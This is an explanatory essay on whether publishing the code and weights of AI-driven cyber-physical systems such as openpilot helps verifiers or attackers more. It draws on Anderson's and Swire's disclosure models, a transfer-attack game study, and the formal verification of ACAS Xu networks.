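# Security versus integrity in cyber-physical systems: what open-source AI code does for verifiers and attackers

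## What integrity, security and openness mean in a machine that acts on the world

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software reads sensors and drives physical equipment. Examples include cars with driver assistance, drones, insulin pumps and power plant controllers. Many of these machines now run AI software, and some makers publish the code, the trained model, or both. Publication lets outsiders check that the machine is what its maker says it is, but it also gives the same material to anyone who wants to make the machine malfunction.

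The driver-assistance system openpilot illustrates the conflict. Its Californian maker, comma.ai, sells a small device with cameras that an owner mounts on the windscreen and plugs into the car's internal network. The device then steers, accelerates and brakes in place of the car's own lane-keeping and cruise control, while the driver watches the road. It works with more than 325 car models, and *comma.ai openpilot*, an independent write-up from 2026, puts the number of users above 20,000. The software carries the MIT licence, according to comma.ai's *openpilot Documentation*, so anyone may copy and change it. An owner can read the code to investigate why the car drifted toward the shoulder, but someone who wants to send that car off the road can read the same code and test ideas in a simulator without owning a car.

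### The control loop

Machines of this kind run a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, and a perception model turns the measurements into a description of what is there. A planner picks a path, a controller converts the path into commands, and actuators (the motors, pumps and valves that do the physical work) carry out the commands. The machine's movement changes what the sensors measure, and the loop starts again.

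*comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), from the same independent site, traces how openpilot turns camera images into driving commands. The cameras deliver 20 frames a second. One neural network condenses a narrow and a wide view of the road into a numerical summary. A second, smaller network takes the last two seconds of summaries and outputs how sharply to turn and how hard to accelerate or brake. Ordinary control code, running 100 times a second, converts these outputs into steering and pedal commands. Every command must then pass through the panda, a microcontroller between the device and the car.

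AI has gradually taken over more of this loop. In earlier versions, a network predicted where a human driver would go, and a hand-written optimiser worked out how to get there. comma.ai replaced the optimiser in 2025. It trained the driving network for the March 2026 release, described in *openpilot 0.11*, inside a simulator that is itself a neural network, built from 2.5 million minutes of driving video. The steering no longer uses the lane lines shown on the driver's screen.

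An owner who looks for the rule openpilot uses to take a bend will find weights instead, the numbers learned in training that determine what a network does. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 380 million of them. The owner can run and probe the weights but cannot read them like a program. The car's behaviour also depends on hand-written code. Gao and colleagues adapted the model to a driving competition and tested it on 433 simulated scenes, with and without a hand-written rule that limits speed according to the network's estimate of the vehicle ahead. The car caused front-end collisions in 15 scenes with the rule and 76 without it, so an inspector who had only the network or only the code would have misjudged the car.

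The panda's program contains no AI. It lets commands through only after the driver has switched on cruise control, cuts them off when the driver brakes, and limits how hard the system may steer. According to comma.ai's *Safety* page, a car steering at that limit needs 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has only 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so the limit gives an alert driver time to take the wheel but does not keep the car in its lane. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai concludes that none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network. This is true of the steering limit and the brake override, but less clearly true of the driver's alertness, because another neural network, reading a different camera, checks whether the driver is watching the road.

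### Two meanings of integrity

Computer security has three standard parts, often called the triad. Confidentiality means that nobody reads what they should not, integrity means that data are correct and nobody has tampered with them, and availability means that the system works when someone needs it. *Security, Resilience and Artificial Intelligence in Cyber Physical Systems*, a set of Georgia Tech lecture slides by Mertoguno, ranks integrity and availability far above confidentiality for the controllers of machines. A wheel-speed reading is of little use to a spy a second later, but a false one can cause a crash at once. Integrity is a part of security in this scheme, so it makes little sense to set one against the other.

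In a wider sense, a system has integrity if it is and does what its maker says, and nobody has altered it without permission. Suppose a maker ships a braking controller that behaves better on a test track than on the road, and tells no one. Every message inside the car is authentic and every byte is as the factory wrote it, so the car has integrity in the narrow sense, even though the maker has deceived the owner. Now suppose an honest maker publishes everything and the car matches the publication exactly, but a stranger who has studied the files finds a pattern of paint that makes it swerve. That car has integrity in both senses but poor security, because it doesn't adequately resist someone who tries to make it misbehave.

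Integrity and security can therefore conflict only in the wider sense, where publishing the code helps an owner confirm the machine's integrity but may also help a stranger defeat its security. Even then the conflict is only partial, because secretly replacing the panda's program damages both, so detecting the replacement helps both.

Integrity in the wider sense also differs from safety. comma.ai's *Limitations* page warns that unexpected steering may occur and that the system may not steer to avoid pedestrians, construction barriers or stopped vehicles. A car that fails in one of these ways is behaving as its maker said it might. The words "without leave" matter too, because openpilot's licence gives everyone permission to change it, and many people run modified copies. comma.ai asks developers of these copies not to weaken the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering, and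 it bans those who do, along with their users, from its servers. An owner who weakens the monitoring anyway makes the car more dangerous without tampering with anything that belongs to someone else.

### What a maker can publish

"Open" and "closed" are too coarse for a system like this, because a maker can publish some parts and withhold others. Source code is the program as people write it. Training data are the recordings the network learned from, and the training pipeline is the code and settings that turn those data into weights. A build recipe is the set of instructions for compiling source code into a binary, the machine code that the device runs. Every unit sold includes the binary, whatever the maker's policy, but one can recover only part of the source code from it.

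| Artefact | In openpilot | What it gives an inspector | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Public | The control code and the panda's limits, in readable form | The same code, to search for flaws |
| Weights | Public | A model to run on chosen scenes, so as to measure its failures | The exact model, on which to rehearse a misleading input |
| Training data | Mostly private, with some public samples | A chance to look for gaps and planted examples | A guide to situations that the data lack |
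| Training pipeline | Private, though posts and papers describe it | A chance to retrain and compare | Hints about which planted data would survive selection |
| Build recipe | Public | A way to build a copy and compare it with the installed one | A way to build a convincing altered copy |
| Installed binary | On every device | The only evidence of what this particular car runs | Something to study even where the source is secret |

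The repository contains the finished weights, but comma.ai has not published the code that trains the simulator. The company has released 100,000 minutes of compressed driving video, only 4 per cent of the amount used to train the 2026 simulator.

Outsiders can change how a production driving model behaves even if they have only its weights. Gao and colleagues, who work at Southeast University in Nanjing, had no access to comma.ai's private pipeline. They ran the shipped openpilot model through their 433 scenes and sorted its failures. It left the road or the route in 132 scenes and caused a front-end collision in 38. They then retrained about 5 per cent of the parameters, which raised the average score from 0.377 to 0.907 out of 1. The lower score doesn't measure how well openpilot drives on a motorway, since comma.ai did not build it to follow a route or turn at junctions. The simulated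 driving and training took about 34 hours on one graphics processor, including one hour for the last training run, and the trained weights ended up 3.9 per cent away from the originals. An attacker could start from the same files, but Gao and colleagues did not test a harmful change, so their work doesn't show how much computing one would take or how well it would stay hidden.

*AutoE2E* (Autoware Foundation Robotaxi Working Group, 2026) provides more than openpilot does. It includes a driving model's saved weights and its training and evaluation code, and names the research datasets used. An outsider could in principle repeat the training, which is impossible with openpilot. The model is therefore easier to inspect than openpilot's, but there is less evidence of how it performs on the road. The group's measurements come from recorded drives, in which the model's choices do not affect what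 it meets next, and the group has not yet demonstrated validated closed-loop driving.

### Four adversaries

Whether publishing something helps or hurts depends on the adversary. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible adversaries of large language models into four types. The scheme also fits a machine such as a car if the user who misuses a chatbot is replaced by an outside attacker, who manipulates the car's inputs through its radio links, its network connection or the road in front of its cameras. The other three types are a supply-chain tamperer, a malicious insider at the maker, and a dishonest maker.

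The outside attacker gains most directly from public weights. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), one of several attack studies to use openpilot, describes openpilot as the only open-source production system of its kind. Defenders can run the same experiments first, but this helps only if they can fix the flaws they find.

A tamperer in the supply chain alters software or data between the maker and the owner. Openpilot's set-up screen asks the user for a web address and installs the software found there. Because the original code is public, a careful owner can compare the copy with it, but a tamperer also has a complete, working system to start from. The supply chain also runs from owners back to the maker. Devices upload driving data to comma.ai by default, and the company trains its models partly on this data from strangers' cars.

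Whether outsiders can detect an insider's change depends largely on where it is made. If an employee slips a few lines into the panda's code, hundreds of outside contributors could notice. The public sees a change to the private training pipeline only as a new set of weights, which would differ from the old ones even without tampering.

If the maker of a closed system is dishonest, the owner can only test how the system behaves. Publishing the source code helps a great deal, while publishing the weights helps less. Zingg and colleagues argue that even when a language model's developer releases the weights, data and pipeline together, users still depend on the developer's honesty, because hardly anyone can confirm that the published data and pipeline produced the published weights. Driving models are smaller, which should make this check easier, but most owners would still be unable to do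 it, because training can require hardware like comma.ai's cluster of roughly 450 graphics processors.

Zingg and colleagues hold that openness can help protect ordinary software against all four adversaries, but deny that it can do the same for language models. A car running openpilot has elements of both. The panda's few thousand lines of limits and checks are ordinary software, which people can read, test and rebuild, while the driving network is as opaque as a language model.

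### Kerckhoffs's principle

Long before software existed, cryptographers considered whether a system could stay secure if its design was known. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher must not depend on keeping the system secret, and that the system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing harm. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

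It is better to keep only the key secret, because a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. A key is a short string of characters, so if an enemy learns it, the owner can generate and distribute another. A design is in every copy of the device and known to everyone who built it. Once it leaks, it can't be made secret again, and somebody has to invent, test and install a different one.

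The open-source drone autopilot ArduPilot applies the principle to a physical machine. According to ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware*, a manufacturer can set up the flight controller to run only firmware (the software built into the device) signed with the manufacturer's private key. Anyone may read and change the autopilot's code, but the altered version will not run on that drone. ArduPilot's developers hold their own key for emergencies, so a manufacturer has to trust them to guard it.

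Kerckhoffs asked that a system remain secure after disclosure. He did not claim that disclosure makes it more secure, though the two claims are easy to confuse when citing him in favour of open source. Whether public code attracts more repairs than attacks is an empirical question. Neural networks pose a further difficulty because no part of them plays the role of the key. A signature stops someone from swapping the network for another, but it doesn't protect against an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that the network gets it wrong, such as by a printed patch on a road. If such an input works, the maker can't block it by issuing a new secret and has to retrain the network or put some other check around it.

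### Why a machine is harder to repair than a website

A web company can often fix a flaw in its own servers the day it learns of it, but the maker of a machine has to get the fix onto equipment that other people own. The patch window, the time between discovering a flaw and installing its fix, can be long in physical systems. Mertoguno gives several reasons. The equipment is expensive and built to last. Much of it has been certified for shock, vibration and electrical interference, and owners often cannot afford to replace it, so defenders have to add protection to old hardware. Some of the processors lack the memory protection that any laptop has, and some run no operating system. Safety approval adds further delay, because a change to approved software can mean testing it again.

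Timing also limits the defences. A controller may have to produce an output every 10 milliseconds, and a security check that makes the output late is itself a hazard.

Attackers can get physical access to the machine. They can buy the same model and take it apart, or walk up to the specific machine they want to attack in a car park. This weakens the case for secrecy, since anyone who buys the machine also gets its closed binary. An attack may also harm people, such as pedestrians, and that harm cannot be undone the way a company can restore a corrupted database from a backup.

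The defender has one advantage from physics, because heavy things keep moving as they were for a moment after the commands stop. Mertoguno gives the example of an airliner whose inner control loop runs 100 times a second, and believes such a system can go without control for one or two cycles, or 10 to 20 milliseconds. He estimates this is enough time for a hijacked controller to crash and a backup to take over.

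Openpilot is an easy case in several of these respects. comma.ai releases new versions over the network more than once a year, and its documentation has described the software as alpha quality, for research purposes only, with the user responsible for obeying local law. An insulin pump maker could not sell its product on those terms. comma.ai can also rely on a driver in the seat, and its safety model assumes that the software can always safely do nothing, whereas a drone that did nothing in the air would fall.

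## Formal models of whether openness favours attackers

Publishing the code of a car or an insulin pump helps both people who want to repair the machine and people who want to attack it find its flaws sooner. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson argues that under certain conditions the two effects cancel out. When he first presented this theorem in 2002, some people took it as a claim that open systems are never better than closed ones. Anderson replied that real systems break the conditions in important ways, and that the theorem is useful because it shows which conditions to examine.

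### Why the two effects can cancel

The mathematics comes from models of how software becomes more reliable with testing. Suppose a program contains many flaws, each with its own small, fixed chance E of being exposed by an hour of random testing. An obvious flaw with an E of 0.1 might turn up after about 10 hours, and an obscure one with an E of 0.0001 after about 10,000. The chance that a flaw survives t hours of testing is exp(−Et), so the chance that it survives and then appears in the next hour is about E × exp(−Et). Adding this up over all the flaws gives the rate of security failures.

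After long testing the obvious flaws have mostly gone, and the very obscure ones hardly ever come up. The flaws that matter most have an E close to 1/t, and each of these adds about 0.37/t to the total. No flaw can add more than that, so the total cannot exceed some constant divided by t. Anderson argues further that in a large program the total stays close to such a value over a wide range of t:

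failure rate ≈ K/t

K depends on the initial quality of the code and is lower for better code. Doubling the testing only halves the failure rate, which is consistent with what engineers have observed since an early study of IBM's mainframe operating systems. A large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing to run for 100,000 hours between failures.

Suppose withholding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. The t hours of past testing without the source then achieve only as much as t/λ hours with it, so more flaws remain, and someone with the source would find them at a rate of λK/t. But attackers don't have the source either and work λ times more slowly, so they find flaws at the original rate of K/t.

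The cancellation fails if only one side has the source. If the maker's staff tested with it for t hours and attackers have only the binary, the attackers search a fully tested program more slowly, and the failure rate falls to K/(λt). Anderson cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems. The table shows the average time an attacker needs to find a flaw when t = 10,000 hours, λ = 4 and K = 1.

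| | Attackers have the source | Attackers lack the source |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders tested with the source | 10,000 hours | 40,000 hours |
| Defenders tested without the source | 2,500 hours | 10,000 hours |

The 2,500-hour figure follows from the arithmetic in Anderson's paper, although it does not appear there. It applies to a closed product that people tested only from outside before its source leaked.

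On these numbers, a maker does best to keep the source private and test with it, as most makers of closed products can. Anderson answers that testing by outsiders soon far exceeds the staff's. Suppose the staff test for 10,000 hours with the source, and outside users then test for a million hours without it. The outsiders' testing is equivalent to 250,000 hours with the source, which brings the total to 260,000. Attackers without the source need four times that, or 1.04 million hours. If the maker had published the source at the start, all 1.01 million hours of testing would have counted in full, and attackers with the source would need 1.01 million hours. The closed product's advantage therefore falls from fourfold to 3 per cent.

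This answer works for an office program with tens of thousands of test users. It works less well for a power plant controller with a few dozen installations, where the staff may do most of the testing it ever gets. Publication would then make the controller harder to attack only if it attracted enough new testers to more than quadruple the total. The size of the lead also depends on λ. If AI tools make binaries easier to read, λ falls towards 1 and all four entries in the table converge.

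### How the symmetry breaks

The theorem requires a program with enough flaws for statistics to work and a shared definition of a flaw. The flaws must be independent and come from the same distribution. Testers must find them at random, and the maker must fix each one as soon as someone finds it, without adding new ones. The testing time must be long compared with the number of flaws but short compared with the number of possible inputs. Publication must also leave K and t unchanged and change λ equally for both sides.

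Anderson compares the result to a theorem about auctions, which holds that every well-behaved type of auction raises the same revenue under ideal conditions. In practice, governments that sold radio spectrum to phone companies under slightly different rules raised very different sums. Economists use the theorem to identify which departures from the ideal matter, and Anderson examines the departures for software for the same purpose.

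Several of them change K, the quality of the code. Programmers who expect strangers to read their work may take more care, and skilled volunteers may prefer open projects. Commercial deadlines lower quality, because a firm that wants to dominate a market ships as soon as the product is good enough. New code also brings new flaws, so a product that gains features quickly can lose reliability as fast as testing adds it. Flaws tend to be more common in the dull parts of a program, such as device drivers, perhaps because managers give these to their least experienced staff. This is a concern in cyber-physical systems, where drivers connect the software to sensors and motors.

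Others change t, the amount of effective testing. In the early 2000s, people reported about fifty vulnerabilities a year in Windows and about fifty in the open-source GNU/Linux, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If users were equally good testers, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. Anderson infers that better code or better testing made up the difference for Linux. This inference is loose because the number of reports also depends on how hard people look. Hostile testers also find more than friendly ones. When the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption. Volunteers may also leave the work to each other, and paid staff are easier to assign to boring components.

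Real testers do not search at random either. After one person has tested a program until it seems sound, another may find several flaws as soon as they try it. Attackers can also concentrate on one weak spot, while defenders have to cover everything. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 of the million, so the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is about one in a thousand. Defenders of open and closed systems both face this disadvantage.

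Flaws can also be related, so that finding one leads people to others. Banks protected cash-machine PINs for about 20 years with special processors that few outsiders had studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology lost most of its value. Obscurity had delayed the discovery of these flaws without reducing their number.

Money and reputation affect how fast a vendor fixes flaws. If a vendor gives outside testers the source, they report more flaws at first, and the vendor has to pay staff to fix them all. Some products combine parts from half a dozen firms that try to blame one another for flaws, and obscure designs make this easier. Governments sometimes want to hear of a flaw first so they can exploit it for a while. Vendors often keep quiet about flaws until publicity forces them to act. In an earlier version of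 the paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson recalls that he gave one vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and that it spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

The theorem fits openpilot's panda better than its driving network. A programmer who finds a flaw in the panda's code can remove it, but the network's flaws are not separate from one another. If a painted pattern fools the network, similar patterns probably will too, and retraining against one may not fix the others. The network fails the theorem's conditions of independence and prompt repair, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that publishing the weights helps attackers and defenders equally.

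### When fixes take time

For physical machines, instant repair is the least realistic of the conditions. A simple calculation, using rates invented for illustration, shows how much depends on it.

Suppose defenders have just found a flaw that attackers do not yet know about but would find independently at a rate of a per day. If the patch window is D days, the chance that attackers find the flaw before the fix is in place is 1 − exp(−aD). With a = 0.01, that chance is 1 per cent for a one-day window and 45 per cent for a 60-day window. If publishing the source makes attackers four times faster (a = 0.04), the chances rise to 4 and 91 per cent. The theorem's cancellation does not apply here, because the defenders have already found the flaw and gain nothing more from the source while owners wait for the update.

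The calculation leaves out the time before defenders discover a flaw, when openness should help them most. If defenders find a given flaw at a rate of d per day and attackers at a rate of a per day, defenders find it first with probability d/(a + d). Attackers fail only if defenders find the flaw first and attackers then miss it throughout the patch window of D days, so they succeed with probability 1 − exp(−aD) × d/(a + d).

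| Illustrative case | Window of 1 day | Window of 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Closed: both sides search at 0.01 per day | 50% | 73% |
| Open: both sides four times faster | 52% | 95% |
| Open: attackers four times faster, defenders twenty times faster | 20% | 92% |

With a one-day window, Anderson's symmetry roughly holds, since speeding up both sides equally raises the attackers' chance only from 50 to 52 per cent. Adding many defenders makes the open system much safer than the closed one when the window is one day, but hardly helps when it is 60 days. With the longer window, even if defenders found every flaw on the day the machine went on sale, attackers would still find 91 per cent of them in time. An open project's odds therefore depend heavily on whether it can update its devices overnight or needs a technician to visit them, even with the same code and volunteers.

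Real cases differ from the sum in both directions. Some flaws stay hidden until the machine is scrapped, which is more likely if the source is closed. A fix in a public repository shows attackers where the flaw was before owners have installed it, so their rate may jump partway through the window. A maker can sometimes switch off the affected feature at once, and defenders who find a flaw before the product goes on sale avoid the window altogether. Only records of real patch delays and of how often two people find the same flaw can give the true values of D and a.

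Eric Rescorla, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004), points out that Anderson's work does not address disclosure, or whether looking for vulnerabilities is worthwhile at all. As Anderson reports it, Rescorla argues that if flaws are numerous and unrelated, removing one makes patched software hardly any safer, while announcing it makes unpatched software trivial to attack. On this view, finding and announcing flaws could do more harm than good. The argument is strongest where owners update slowly, as many owners of machines do.

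### What attackers learn from each attempt

The attackers in Anderson's model try things at random and never get better at it. Peter Swire, an American law professor who was President Clinton's chief counsellor for privacy, builds his model around what attackers learn. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) begins with two slogans that cannot both hold everywhere: the programmers' saying "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime poster's warning "loose lips sink ships".

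Swire asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and, separately, how much it helps defenders. Disclosure that helps defenders a lot and attackers little fits the open-source paradigm. In the military paradigm, disclosure helps attackers a lot and defenders little, so the defender should not disclose. Disclosure that helps both sides a lot is classed as information sharing. The last category, public domain, covers facts that are already public, so disclosing them makes little difference to either side.

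*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), the draft from which the model grew, explains why the model so often favours openness for computers. Its example is a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser but will not catch someone who has seen it before or heard about it from a friend. Hiding a defence therefore works best when attackers get one try, learn little from it and cannot tell others. Software sold in millions of copies meets none of these conditions. Suppose a designer sets traps on eleven of the twelve routes into a program, so that a wrong guess permanently disables that copy. An attacker with a single copy would be taking a serious risk, but one with many copies can try each route in turn and post the answer online.

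This distinction also applies among the machines grouped together as "cyber-physical". A mass-produced car resembles packaged software, because attackers can practise on one for months and use what they learn on others of the same model. An electricity grid resembles the pit. Swire suggests that attackers might need to disable three of five control centres in a particular order and couldn't rehearse this, so hidden defences could work very well. Publishing a detailed simulator would weaken that protection by letting attackers rehearse.

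A defender can also make every attack more like a first attempt. Swire proposes moving the traps at random, or shipping software in many slightly different versions so that an attack on one copy fails on the next. Hidden surveillance stays useful under repeated attack because an intruder can walk past a concealed camera many times without learning where it is. Secrecy also somewhat delays unskilled attackers, who follow other people's instructions and give up when a step fails.

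Who has to apply the defence matters as much as who attacks. An army can confidentially tell its own soldiers about a weakness and order them to fix it. A software maker may have to reach many strangers, cannot tell only the friendly ones, and cannot make any of them install the fix. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more in the software maker's situation. A carmaker whose customers own their cars is in the same situation. The conclusion concerns whether news of the fix reaches people, who may still be slow to act on it.

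The model's weakness is its lack of quantities. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praises the paper but calls it only semi-mathematical, since the variables take the values "high" and "low". Two experts could classify the same car differently, and the model offers no way to settle the disagreement. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected to the comparison with physical security. People notice when someone steals a chair, but they may never know that someone has broken into their computer. A hacked car falls between these cases, because everyone will notice that it swerved but perhaps nobody will learn why. Defenders do not learn from attacks they cannot recognise, but attackers do, so attackers may do most of the learning in Swire's model.

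### The cost of revealing one fact

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, quantify the effect of a very small disclosure. They study adversarial examples in transfer attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the target model and builds the misleading input on a substitute. The defender chooses between an ordinary model and a "defended" one, trained or equipped to resist such inputs, and the attacker makes the same choice for the substitute.

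Fenaux and colleagues ran nine published attacks on 181 image classifiers, using 18 of the models as substitutes and the rest as targets. On average, the attacks worked better when the substitute and target were both defended or both ordinary, so an attacker gains from knowing whether the target is defended. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, ordinary targets misclassified 77 per cent of the altered images when the attacker used an ordinary substitute and 27 per cent when the substitute was a typical defended model. Defended targets misclassified 15 per cent with the ordinary substitute and 21 per cent with the defended one.

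They measured the gain by comparing two games. In the first (a Nash game), the defender keeps the choice secret, so both sides in effect move at the same time. In the second (a Stackelberg game), the defender announces the choice, so the attacker moves second and can respond. The table gives the percentage of images that the target got wrong under VNI-FGSM, one of the nine attacks, on ImageNet, the larger image collection.

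| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary substitute | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended substitute | 34.84 | 36.41 |

A defender who must announce a choice will pick the defended model. The attacker then uses a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41 per cent. A defender who can keep the choice secret does best by choosing at random, using the ordinary model about 22 per cent of the time. The attacker can then no longer be sure of using a substitute that matches the defender's model, and the expected error rate falls to 36.07 per cent. Announcing the choice therefore raises the expected error rate by 0.34 of a percentage point, or about 17 of the 5,000 test images.

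Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 pairings of nine attacks with two image collections, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could choose the best of the nine attacks as well as the substitute, disclosure hurt the defender by 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet and had no effect on CIFAR-10.

No maker would change its publication policy over a fifth of a percentage point, but anyone who holds that disclosure never reduces security has to give up or restrict that claim. The defender revealed only one yes-or-no fact, with no weights, code or description of the defence, and still lost some security. The result may not generalise far, because the rules of the game fix its direction in advance and the experiment could measure only the size of the loss. A defender who announces a single fixed choice can do as well as a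 secretive one or worse, but never better, because the model contains no outside inspectors who might improve the defence.

The disadvantage also arises from the rule that a defender who moves first must commit to one model and cannot announce a mixture. Because one side's gain in this game is the other's loss, a standard theorem of game theory implies that a defender would lose nothing by publishing the 22 per cent policy and hiding only each day's draw. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, with the random draw in place of the key. A carmaker could publish how it defends its cars while keeping secret which version a given car is running today.

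The figures are a poor guide to how much publishing weights helps attackers. Fenaux and colleagues chose transfer attacks partly because they regard white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's internals, as unrealistic against most deployed systems, whose makers guard the weights. Openpilot's maker publishes its weights, so an attacker needs no substitute model, and the one-percentage-point figure does not indicate the damage in that case. The study does show that models released by others can help attackers even when a maker keeps its own weights secret. Earlier tests had used only ordinary substitutes. When the researchers used defended substitutes from a public collection, the strongest attack on defended CIFAR-10 targets added 17.19 points of error instead of 4.61.

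### The argument from experience

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept the premise that all these models share. If a maker builds in every good defence and also hides the design, attackers may well have a harder time, because they first have to work out how the system functions. But Hall and colleagues object that, over the years, a maker that relies on secrecy gets a false sense of safety and loses the outside criticism that would have improved the product. In Anderson's terms, secrecy gives a maker a higher λ now but a worse K and a smaller t later.

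Their evidence is the history of computer security. Companies used to threaten people who reported flaws, and some still do, but many now pay for such reports. The American standards agency NIST chooses encryption methods through public competitions that require entrants to publish their full designs. Researchers broke one method, SIDH, with an attack that also defeated a leading candidate for quantum-resistant encryption. Organisations once freely published "anonymous" records of people's web searches and film viewing. Experts voiced doubts, but organisations changed their practice only after researchers publicly showed that they could put names to some of the entries.

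This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because nobody can rerun the same decades with closed designs. Hall and colleagues say that much of the field's knowledge is folklore and institutional memory. They also cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open source helps only if people actually study the code and developers fix it promptly. Anderson wished for a study of a program that had split into open and closed versions, which would be a fairer test.

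Hall and colleagues favour graded disclosure over making everything public. The finder tells the maker privately and the public later, so that a fix can come first. This shortens the time between the public announcement and the repair, when slow patching does most harm. They also list ways in which AI differs from the systems on which the security field based its lessons. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private. Publishing the measure that a model optimises can help people game it, and they know of no good parallel for this in security. Others have suggested to them that biosecurity is a better comparison for AI than computer security, since vulnerabilities in biology are also hard to fix. A car whose neural network needs retraining, and whose owner seldom updates it, presents a somewhat similar difficulty.

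### A maker with something to hide

In all these models, the maker wants the machine to be secure. Even Anderson's vendors who withhold news of a flaw would prefer that it did not exist. By contrast, a maker who rigs a braking controller for the test track already knows where the misconduct is, so closing the source slows only the inspectors. If an inspector with the source would need 500 hours to find the deception, then with λ = 4 an inspector without it would need 2,000. The maker also cannot be relied on to repair the behaviour promptly, because it is deliberate.

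Swire comes closest to covering this case. In the 2001 draft, Swire distinguishes the effect of openness on security from what he calls an accountability effect, which includes checking that a system's owner complies with the law. In one example, a law school receives grades from a university computer system. If engineering students wrote part of the software, they may have left themselves a way to change their marks, so the law school has reason to ask for the code. Swire also argues that monopolies and government agencies tend to hide more than is good for society.

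Swire's later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, adds that firms also keep secrets to stay ahead of competitors. When a maker refuses to publish its code, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is protecting a trade secret, such as a clever planner, or hiding an embarrassing bug or a fraud. How much an owner gains from open code therefore depends partly on how likely the maker is to cheat. Neither Anderson's formula nor the game that Fenaux and colleagues analyse includes that likelihood.

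## What inspectors can verify when a model's code, weights and data are open

If a maker might be dishonest, what it publishes helps customers only to the extent that outsiders can check it. How much they can check depends mostly on the software's type and size. Inspectors have had their best results with neural networks of a few hundred neurons that recommend which way an aircraft should turn.

### Proofs about small networks

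ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. From the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, it chooses one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn left or right. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because of concerns about the memory of certified aircraft hardware, they explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Reluplex* (2017) that this isn't enough for a network, which accepts a continuous range of inputs and may go wrong between the tested points.

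Their program, Reluplex, is a verifier. The user gives it the network's weights and a property the network should have, for example that it never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex then searches for an input that breaks the property. Unless it runs out of time, it either returns such an input (a counterexample) or reports that none exists, which amounts to a proof that the property holds.

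A network with two neurons, adapted from one that Katz and colleagues use, is small enough to check by hand. Each neuron ends in a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. The network computes

A = max(0, x), B = max(0, −x), y = A + B

and an alarm sounds when y reaches 0.5. The property to check is that the alarm stays silent whenever the car is within 0.4 metres of the centre.

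The verifier starts with a quick estimate. If x lies between −0.4 and 0.4, neither A nor B can exceed 0.4, so y cannot exceed 0.8. That does not rule out 0.5, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, B is zero and y = A, which is at most 0.4. If x is zero or less, A is zero and y = B, which is also at most 0.4. The two cases cover every possible x, so the property is proved for all of them. Testing could not have proved this, because there are infinitely many inputs.

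If the range widens to 0.6 metres, y can reach 0.5 in the first case, and the verifier returns x = 0.5 as a counterexample. Anyone can confirm it by running the network once.

Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them, like each of the ACAS Xu networks, has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Reluplex starts from a rough guess at all the values in the network and repairs one inconsistency at a time. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only if that ReLU keeps needing repair. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

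The researchers tried ten properties. In about 11 hours of computing they proved two of them, both about aircraft directly ahead, on 42 networks each. After another 11 hours on a single network, they found a counterexample, an input on which the network's advice conflicted with the original table. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The program could not settle one property. Another failed on 35 networks, but that property described the system's intended behaviour poorly. The networks tended to repeat their previous advice, apparently by design, and the researchers later judged this acceptable.

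### One query for both sides

A verifier can also measure how easily a small disturbance changes a network's output. Katz and colleagues took five situations and checked whether changing each input by at most δ could alter the advice. In one situation, Reluplex found such a change for δ = 0.05 in 24 seconds and took about 10 minutes to prove that none exists for δ = 0.025.

The counterexample for 0.05 is an adversarial example. With the published weights, an engineer can run this query to find where the network needs retraining, and an attacker can run it to find which false sensor readings would change the aircraft's advice. In the lane example, if the car is 0.4 metres from the centre and an attacker can shift the sensor's reading by 0.1 metres, changing the reading to the counterexample x = 0.5 sets off a false alarm.

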